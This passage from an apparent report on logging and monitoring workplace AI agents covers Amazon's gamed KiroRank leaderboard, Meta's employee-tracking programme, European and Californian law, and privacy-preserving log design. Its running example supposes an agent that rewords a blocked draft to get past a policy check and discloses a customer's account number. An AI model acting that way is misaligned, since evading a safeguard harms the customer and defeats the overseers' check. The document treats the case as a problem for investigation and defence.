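Some Amazon employees raised the company's computing costs by giving agents pointless tasks to climb KiroRank, an internal AI leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. At Meta, Munis reports, some staff ran agents for hours to increase their token use.

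Amazon had told staff that the counts would play no part in performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times that they thought managers watched the counts anyway. They had some reason to think so, because one employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management complained of too little AI use. Mediaweek adds that the complaint came in a performance review, though this doesn't prove that anyone used the KiroRank score in the review. Workers respond to what they believe managers are looking at, so a promise won't stop them from gaming the count if they don't trust it.

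Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May 2026, according to the Miami Herald. The company said the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging staff to use AI, but employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, gave their account some support when he told staff that the ranking had created extra costs and asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

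All of this comes from leaked remarks and a few anonymous employees. It is good evidence that people could inflate the score and that some did, but nobody has published how many did or what share of the tokens they wasted.

According to LatestLY's *Amazon AI Leaderboard Shut Down*, Amazon now looks at "normalised deployments" instead of raw tokens. A deployment is a release of software into use, so the new count is closer to a measure of results. But a team could still raise a simple count of releases by splitting one change into five. Accenture's weekly log-ins are even easier to inflate, because a worker can open a tool and close it without using it.

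Usage counts are more useful for decisions about tools than about people. If 40 of the 50 people in a department never open an agent the company pays for, the company should find out why, and it can do so without publishing anyone's score.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

The best-documented case of using staff records for training also comes from Meta. In April 2026 the company announced that it was installing software called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) on its US employees' computers. MCI captured employees' clicks, keystrokes and screenshots whether or not they used an agent, but an employer would log the same kinds of data from an agent that operates a screen.

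#### What it captured

Meta used software to record employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and to take occasional screenshots. It wanted to teach its models how people use computers, including tasks that were hard for the models, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. The software eventually covered more than 200 apps and sites, according to a Reuters report in Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026).

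The monitoring also extended to people who did not have the software. Meta told staff in other countries that MCI would capture the conversation if they wrote to an American colleague who had it switched on.

One employee analysed MCI's log files with help from Anthropic's Claude and concluded that the software also had access to code changes, web addresses, copied text, and the times when a computer went to sleep and woke up. The analysis, which other employees reproduced, also found that MCI stored the data it collected unencrypted and was attached to Meta's existing data security software. If that is right, a tool installed for security had become a source of training data. Meta called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about the details.

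#### Meta's limits and the objections

Meta said it would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance, and that it had safeguards for sensitive content. Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents* reports that managers would have no access to the data. In leaked audio of a staff meeting on 30 April, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told employees that no human was watching what they did on their computers. Common Dreams reports that he defended the programme by arguing that models learn from watching capable people work and that few competitors had as many strong engineers to learn from.

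Most of these promises cover how Meta would use the data, but many of the objections were to collecting it at all. Staff worried that MCI would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and at first they could not opt out. Employees who asked about privacy reviews received no completed ones, according to *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*. Some also feared that they were training their own replacements, as Meta planned to start laying off 10% of its workforce on 20 May.

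Meta also said that it would separate the data from information identifying the employee, so nobody could look up or delete one person's records. That would stop a manager from searching for a worker by name, but also prevent a worker from having a captured medical letter removed. Taking a name off a record does not make its contents anonymous, because colleagues could easily recognise the author of a message about a particular project and illness.

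In June, Meta allowed staff to pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time and to request exemptions. According to the memo quoted by Paul (2026) in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*, the company still had confidence in its original privacy protections but had heard the concerns about personal data on work devices. A pause helps with tasks workers can anticipate, such as filling in a tax form, but is less useful when a message appears without warning.

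#### The exposure

Meta halted its employee mouse-tracking programme on 22 June after an employee filed a security complaint that sensitive data was open to the whole company. The cause was a fault in internal permissions, not an outside attack, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). The exposed material included transcriptions, private conversations and performance-related data, and one employee said it also included personal tax and medical records (Quartz, 2026). Meta rated the exposure 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 0 is the most serious.

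Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, but the value of that statement depends on how well Meta had recorded who opened the data. The known harm is that the data was exposed, and there is no public evidence that a manager used MCI data against anyone. But for a time, Meta could not have relied on its access controls to keep its promise that managers would not see the data.

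The programme was still suspended two months after Meta halted it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta has not cancelled it and has indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. The company has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

### What monitoring does to the people monitored

Law professors who commented on MCI expected it to affect staff even if nobody misused the data. Ifeoma Ajunwa of Yale told Reuters that logging keystrokes put office workers under a degree of real-time surveillance that previously only delivery drivers and gig workers had experienced. Valerio De Stefano of York University in Toronto argued that workers' awareness of the surveillance is enough to shift power towards the employer. According to Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic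 AI model training*, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in 2025 that such tools were changing workers' expectations of privacy.

The protests at Meta are consistent with these views, but they don't measure how monitoring affected the average employee. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that staff posted flyers in at least five American offices in May and that over 1,600 people had signed the petition by mid-June. The number later passed 1,800, or about 2% of Meta's staff worldwide. The share who objected was probably much higher, because signing a petition is risky shortly before layoffs. The layoffs also make it hard to tell how much of the anger was about monitoring. Workers with secure jobs at another company might be much calmer about the same software.

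An employer can estimate how a new form of monitoring affects its own staff by introducing it in stages. For example, an employer with 40 similar teams could choose 20 at random to start in January and start the rest in July. Until July, it would compare the two groups' customer complaints, resignations and answers to an anonymous survey about stress. If complaints fall from 12 to 9 per thousand emails in the monitored teams and from 12 to 10 in the others, the best estimate of the effect is a reduction of one per thousand, because complaints fell by two without monitoring. With only 20 teams in each group, a difference that small could be due to chance.

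The results should come from a source other than the monitoring. An employer that counted agent runs would probably find that monitoring increased them, as KiroRank's designers might have found.

### Whether monitoring drives staff to other tools

Critics of heavy monitoring often argue that it drives staff to unapproved tools, so the employer sees less. This is plausible, because a worker who knows that a manager reads every prompt has good reason to ask awkward questions on a personal phone, and those questions might include a customer's details.

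The reporting on Amazon and Meta doesn't establish that this happened at either company. Amazon staff who believed that managers were watching ran more work through the approved tool, because the ranking rewarded use. So monitoring probably leads workers to use an agent more if they expect trouble for using it too little, and to keep things out of the log if they expect trouble for what they type.

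Pointless runs can also leave the employer worse informed. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of good runs, and staff add 3,000 pointless runs a day to improve their scores. The detector then raises 30 more false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, they take five hours to read, which leaves less time to examine a run that disclosed a customer's data.

Workers can move some of their questions to other tools without doing harm. If they ask about knee operations on their own phones instead of through the company's agent, the company loses no records it needs and no longer has to protect the answers. Doing company work in tools the company doesn't log is harmful, especially when the work involves customer data.

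After tightening monitoring, an employer can check whether staff have moved work to other AI services. If use of the approved agent falls by a third while the same people send as many customer emails as before, and the company's network records more connections to other AI services, some of the work has probably moved. A fall in use alone proves little, since staff may have dropped trivial tasks. Department totals are enough for this comparison. Tracing connections to individuals would give staff another reason to use a phone that isn't on the company's network.

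## Limiting what employers collect, see and keep

An employer that expects complaints has reason to record everything its agents do and keep the records for years, while its staff have reason to want less recorded and the records deleted sooner. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs for some AI systems and sets a minimum period for keeping them, but the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires employers to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

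An employer can usually obey both, because a log does not have to contain the full text of every prompt and draft. But an investigator may need a detail that the log leaves out.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category based mostly on what a system is for. According to Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), Article 12 requires the provider to build such a system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system once it is in use. It lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events to record.

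Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, including employers that use these systems at work. Microsoft's default retention period of 30 days would be too short to meet this requirement.

An employer that rents an agent may not control the agent's logs. In that case, the provider may be the only party with a duty to keep them. The employer's contract with the provider should state how the employer will get the logs after a complaint.

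Article 26 also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but it doesn't require their consent.

The European Commission's *Article 26* applies the six-month minimum "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. An employer therefore can't cite the AI Act as a reason to keep every worker's prompts for six months, whatever they contain.

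None of these duties applies yet to the high-risk uses most relevant to offices. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, unprepared national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected.

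### Why many office agents fall outside these duties

The agent in the customer email case looks up a record and drafts a message. Neither task is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Articles 12, 19 and 26 would not apply to the agent even after December 2027. The list includes AI that screens job applicants, decides on promotion or dismissal, or assesses whether a person is creditworthy. Lewis Silkin points out that not every system in the listed areas, such as employment, is high-risk.

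The software that checks the logs may be high-risk even though the agent is not, because the list also covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A reviewer model that rates each salesperson from the traces is probably a high-risk system. A model that only looks for agents leaking data is less likely to be one, but the line is unclear when every run is linked to a named worker.

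### Privacy law in Europe

The GDPR applies to an agent log whenever an entry relates to an identifiable person, and a worker's prompt nearly always does. Three GDPR rules matter most here.

Purpose limitation means an employer must state why it collects data and may not use it for a purpose incompatible with that one. A company that logs prompts to investigate disclosures can't simply start using the logs to rank staff. It would first have to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, what staff could reasonably expect, and how the change might harm them.

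Under the minimisation rule, an employer may collect only what the purpose requires. If a count of opened files is enough to detect snooping, the employer has no good reason to log the files' contents.

Employers must complete a written impact assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes the monitoring, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. European regulators say that systematic monitoring of employees' workstations and internet activity, for example, probably needs one. Employers can rarely avoid these rules by asking workers to consent, since few people feel free to refuse their employer.

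#### Bărbulescu v. Romania

The leading European judgment on employers reading workers' messages concerned a Romanian sales engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu. His employer had him open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. In July 2007 it monitored the account for about a week. It then confronted him with 45 pages of transcripts, which included messages to his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him. In 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held, by eleven votes to six, that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life.

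The employer had banned personal use of its computers. The Court held that an employer's rules cannot reduce private social life at work to zero, so a rule against asking the agent personal questions would not entitle a company to read them all. The Court told national judges to consider:

1. whether the employer told the worker in advance that it might monitor, and how;
2. how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered only the flow of messages or also their content;
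3. whether the employer had a legitimate reason, which has to be weightier for content;
4. whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
5. what happened to the worker as a result, and whether the employer used the results for its stated purpose;
6. what safeguards the worker had.

An investigator who opens the trace of the one run that produced the customer email has a clear reason and reads little else. They would find it harder to answer the fourth question if they read everything the worker typed that month.

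#### Germany and the United Kingdom

German workers can elect a works council, which has a right of co-determination over technical systems intended to monitor staff behaviour or performance. The courts interpret "intended" broadly, so a system counts if the employer could use it that way. An agent product that logs prompts under workers' names almost certainly qualifies. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

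In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT through private accounts. One reason for the ruling was that the employer could not see what staff typed. The council would have a much stronger case against a company product with logs that managers can open.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said in its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers that employers should tell staff what they monitor and why, choose the least intrusive method that works, and carry out an impact assessment where the risk is high. In January 2026 the ICO published an early report on AI agents, less formal than guidance, warning that companies may define an agent's purpose too broadly and that agents may process more personal data than a task needs. The company remains responsible for what its agent does with the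 data.

### American notice laws and California's new statutes

American law has traditionally required employers to disclose monitoring more than to limit it. National Law Review's *California's New Workplace Surveillance Law* lists electronic monitoring laws in Delaware, New Jersey and New York, and recent changes in Maine and Connecticut. New York employers that monitor email, phone calls or internet use must notify workers in writing when hiring them, and workers must acknowledge the notice. The law does not require employers to show that they need the data. New Jersey's much narrower law covers tracking devices in vehicles.

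On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed three bills on AI and workplace surveillance, according to National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* (2026). None of them requires or forbids ordinary agent logs.

AB 1883 comes closest to setting such limits. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), defines a workplace surveillance tool as almost anything that collects employees' data, communications or actions without a person watching directly, which seems to include a log of prompts. But the law bans only two uses of such tools with AI: inferring a person's emotional state and collecting data from the nervous system. An earlier version went further and banned using these tools to break labour or civil rights law, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

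California's ban on inferring emotions could still apply to some reviewer models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026), and from then a California employer should not have a model label workers "frustrated" or "disengaged" based on their prompts. The EU also bans emotion recognition at work, but the European Commission interprets that ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or typing rhythm, and not from the words a person writes.

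SB 947, which applies from 1 July 2027, concerns discipline and dismissal. It covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). The law excludes databases, so a log alone would not count, but a model that scores workers from the log could. An employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone on the strength of such a score alone. If it relies mainly on the score, it must:

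- have a person corroborate the decision, and drop the score if that person can't;
- tell the worker in writing that it relied on the software and that a person reviewed the decision;
- describe, on request, the worker's own data that the software used.

The reviewer may corroborate the score with the same data that produced it, which is a weak safeguard if the data is wrong. For example, a model might score a worker as a security risk because the database recorded an agent's forty look-ups under the worker's name. A reviewer who reread the database log would find all forty and confirm the score. An employer should also check the agent product's log, which the law allows but does not require.

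SB 947 also gives employers a reason to keep evidence. Once a worker has shown in court that the employer used such software, the employer must prove either that it did not rely mainly on the software or that it followed the rules. That will be difficult if the employer has kept only the score.

The remaining law, AB 1331, bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms, as the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) shows. The summary on the same page also mentions locker rooms, break rooms and off-duty hours, but the enacted text protects none of these.

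### Recording fields instead of text

The simplest way to protect people is never to store their words, because nobody can leak or browse text that the company doesn't have. The log can record that the agent opened one customer file, that the file contained financial data, and that the policy check blocked a draft under rule 14, without storing the file or the draft.

If the employer chose not to record a field, an investigator can never use the log to check a rule that depends on it. Even when fields are recorded, their accuracy depends on the person or software that filled them in. If the software classed the customer's file as "contact details" when it also contained a payment history, an investigator could not detect the mistake from a log without text.

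#### Keyed hashes

Some fields, such as a customer's account number, identify a person on their own. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes, which are codes that software computes from the data and a secret key.

The hash needs a secret key because an ordinary hash of a short number is easy to reverse. There are only 100 million eight-digit account numbers, so a computer that hashes a million a second can try them all in 100 seconds and find the one that matches the log. An attacker without the key can't compute the keyed hashes to compare.

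The same account always produces the same code, so a security team can still see that an agent opened forty different files, or that three runs concerned the same customer. But a keyed hash only reveals exact matches. If the agent wrote the account number out in words, the code for the digits would not appear in the second draft, and a search for it would wrongly suggest that the email did not contain the account number.

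### Names that two people must unlock

An employer can pseudonymise the log by replacing workers' names with codes and keeping the list that matches codes to names under separate control. Reviewers then see "worker 4471" and learn the name only if they need it.

The company can stop a single manager from looking up names by encrypting the list and splitting the key between two people, such as the head of security and a member of the works council. Suppose the key is 7391. The software picks a random number, say 2846, for one of them and gives the other the difference, 4545. The two numbers add up to the key. (If the random number is larger than the key, the software adds 10,000 to the key before subtracting, and the holders drop the leading 1 from the sum.) Either number alone is compatible with all 10,000 possible keys, so it reveals nothing about the real one. The same method works for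 real keys, which are much longer.

The company also has to decide what justifies unlocking a name. An alert alone is too weak a reason. In the earlier example, 1,000 workers each start ten runs a day, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of good runs. Each worker starts 200 runs in a month of 20 working days. The chance that none of them triggers a false alarm is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If every alert revealed a name, the company would identify about 87% of its innocent workers within a month. A reviewer could instead read each flagged run under its code first, and the two people would unlock a name only if the reviewer confirmed a problem. The detector's four true alerts a day would then lead to about 80 unlockings a month.

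The arrangement slows an investigator down, perhaps by a day if one of the two people is away. The company therefore needs deputies, and a way to stop an agent at once without knowing whose it is. Codes also may not hide a worker's identity. If only one person handles a certain customer, any colleague who sees that customer's name in the trace knows who worker 4471 is. Changing the codes every month makes it harder to profile a worker, but an investigator could then miss that the same worker's agent had reworded blocked drafts in March, April and May.

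### Separate stores and deletion dates

Employers can keep metadata and text in separate stores and let different people open each. A single permissions mistake, like the one that exposed Meta's employee data, would then be less likely to reveal everything. An investigator needs access to both stores and a shared trace identifier to match the entries. If the software fails to write that identifier, the investigator may be unable to tell which run produced a given draft.

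Storing text and metadata separately also lets a company delete them on different schedules. At 10,000 runs a day, a leak exposes the text of 1.8 million runs if the company keeps text for 180 days, but only 300,000 if it keeps text for 30. The company could still keep the metadata for six months or longer.

How long an employer should keep text depends on how late complaints arrive, which the employer can look up. Suppose 150 of the last 200 complaints about emails came within 30 days and 190 within 90 days. If text were deleted after 30 days, the investigator would lack it in 25% of cases. If it were deleted after 90 days, that would fall to 5%. When a complaint arrives, someone must be able to suspend deletion only for that run.

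Notes that agents save between tasks are an exception, because an investigator may need the text a note was based on for as long as the note exists. The company can limit how long it keeps that text by giving the notes an expiry date too.

Deletion can also damage a hash chain. If the software computed each record's hash from the full text, an auditor can't recompute the hash after the text is deleted. The chain should therefore contain only a keyed hash of the text, with the text stored elsewhere. The company can then delete a draft and leave the chain intact. If the recipient of the customer email later supplies a copy, the company can hash its wording and check it against the chain. This works only if the wording is identical, including punctuation, so before hashing, the software should remove formatting that mail programs change.

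### Looking at groups instead of individuals

Many questions about agents don't concern any individual. A company may want to know what staff use an agent for, or which tasks most often end in a block. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, answers such questions about conversations with its Claude models while limiting what analysts see. It works in stages:

1. A model extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details.
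2. Software groups conversations with similar attributes.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, again without personal details.
4. The system drops groups that are too small, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information.

When records are grouped by task, analysts see "drafting replies to billing complaints" but not who wrote them. Grouping can also reveal things that reading individual traces would miss. Anthropic used Clio, which groups conversations, to find coordinated misuse that looked harmless in any single conversation.

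A system like this can't explain a single customer email. It also suits large companies better than small ones. If a group needs at least 25 people, a department of 12 never appears in the results, and neither does a rare fault. Simple totals can also reveal what one person did. If a report shows 410 runs for a team of 30, and another for the same week shows 395 for the team without Maria, anyone who sees both can work out that Maria started 15.

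### A ban on performance use, and access for workers

A company can promise in a policy, or better, in an agreement with the works council, not to use agent logs to assess performance. This promise barely hinders investigations, because an investigator can find out why an email disclosed an account number without ranking staff. Managers lose one way to measure performance, but agent logs are a poor measure of it.

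Amazon's staff had such a promise and many did not believe it, so technical controls should make it hard to break. Managers should have no access to individual records, or to scores and summaries made from the log. The ban needs an exception for serious misconduct, because the company might otherwise be unable to act against a worker who deliberately used an agent to steal customer data. That exception should be narrow, or managers could cite "security" to look up anything they liked.

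Workers who can read their own records can check whether the company is doing what it promised. In the EU and UK, people have a right to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. A page in the agent product where workers can see their own runs would be quicker than a formal request, for both workers and the company.

Investigators also benefit, because workers know things that are not in the log. The worker in the customer email case could explain that a scheduled run compiled the report at 22:15, or that the agent made the look-ups recorded under her name.

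Giving workers a copy creates two manageable problems. First, someone has to remove other people's data from it, as SB 947 also requires for the descriptions it entitles workers to receive. Second, a worker under suspicion might learn what the company knows and change their story to fit. The employer can address this by briefly delaying the copy during an active investigation, provided someone other than the investigator approves the delay and it ends on a fixed date.

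### The customer email at three levels of detail

Suppose three companies face the same complaint about the same email.

- Full content: the log contains the worker's request, the customer's record, both drafts and the approval screen, with names.
- Redacted content: the log contains the same text, but software has replaced names, account numbers and similar details with codes.
- Metadata only: the log contains times, tools, results, the rule behind each block, coded identities, and a hash of each draft, but no text.

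| Question | Full content | Redacted content | Metadata only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the policy check block a draft, and under which rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many customer files did the agent open? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the manager approve the exact text that went out? | Yes | Yes | Yes, by comparing hashes |
| Who set the task? | Yes | Once two people unlock the name | Once two people unlock the name |
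| Did the approval screen show the earlier block? | Yes | Yes | Only if the log has a field for it |
| What did the agent change after the block? | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Did the email disclose the account number? | Yes | Usually | No |
| Did the worker ask for the number to be included? | Yes | Usually | No |
| What else did the worker ask about that day? | Yes | Often | No |

("Yes" means that the log can answer the question, whatever the answer is.)

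When the log keeps full content, as in the bottom row, anyone who can open it can read the worker's question about recovering from a knee operation. Redaction gives her limited protection. It removes identifiers such as names and numbers, but "how long do people need to recover from a knee operation" contains none, so the subject of her question stays readable.

Redaction can also fail in the same way as the policy check. If the agent wrote the account number out in words, software that looks for digits would miss it. The redacted log would then show a code in the first draft and the full number, in words, in the second. This would be excellent evidence of what the agent did, but it would expose the account number in the log as well as in the email.

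Metadata can't show what the email disclosed, but an investigator can find out without any text from the agent's log by comparing the email with the customer's file. The mail server probably has a copy of the email, the recipient certainly had one, and the file is still in the database. The worker's request and the blocked draft, which never left the company, would be recorded only in the agent's log.

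A fourth option is for the software to hold each run's text temporarily and delete it when the run ends, unless the policy check blocked something, in which case it stores the request and the drafts for 90 days. If blocks occur in 2% of runs, the company keeps text from 200 runs a day instead of 10,000. Those 200 include the run with the customer email but not the one with the question about the knee operation.

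The method fails when the cause lies in a run that no check blocked. If the first draft had passed the check, the company would have the email but not the request, and could only ask the worker whether she had told the agent to include the number. She might not remember, or might have reason to deny it. A company whose agents handle medical or legal files may reasonably decide to keep the full text of those runs and only metadata from the rest.

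### Who gains power from the records

Chan and colleagues write that making agents more visible has implications for privacy and the concentration of power. They also warn that companies providing access to agents would hold substantial power if society came to depend on them. A vendor that stores the logs of thousands of employers could learn how whole professions work, which no single employer can do.

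An employer with full logs can study how each worker does the job, while the worker may not know who has read the log or why. Encrypting the log reduces this imbalance if looking up a name requires two keys and a workers' representative holds one of them, because the employer must then explain itself to someone it does not control. If the employer holds all the keys, encryption does not change the imbalance.

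Logs can also protect workers. If a manager blames a worker for the customer email, the worker needs the log to prove that the agent reworded the draft and the manager approved it. The log can also help hold senior people to account, but only if it covers them, so executives' agents should write to the same log under the same rules as everyone else's.

Employers also need to log searches of the log, recording who searched, why and which records they opened. If workers' representatives can read this search log, they can see whether a manager has been looking through one person's agent runs. Many companies, especially small ones, have no such representatives. An outside auditor could check the searches once or twice a year instead, but a firm of ten people may be unwilling to pay for this.
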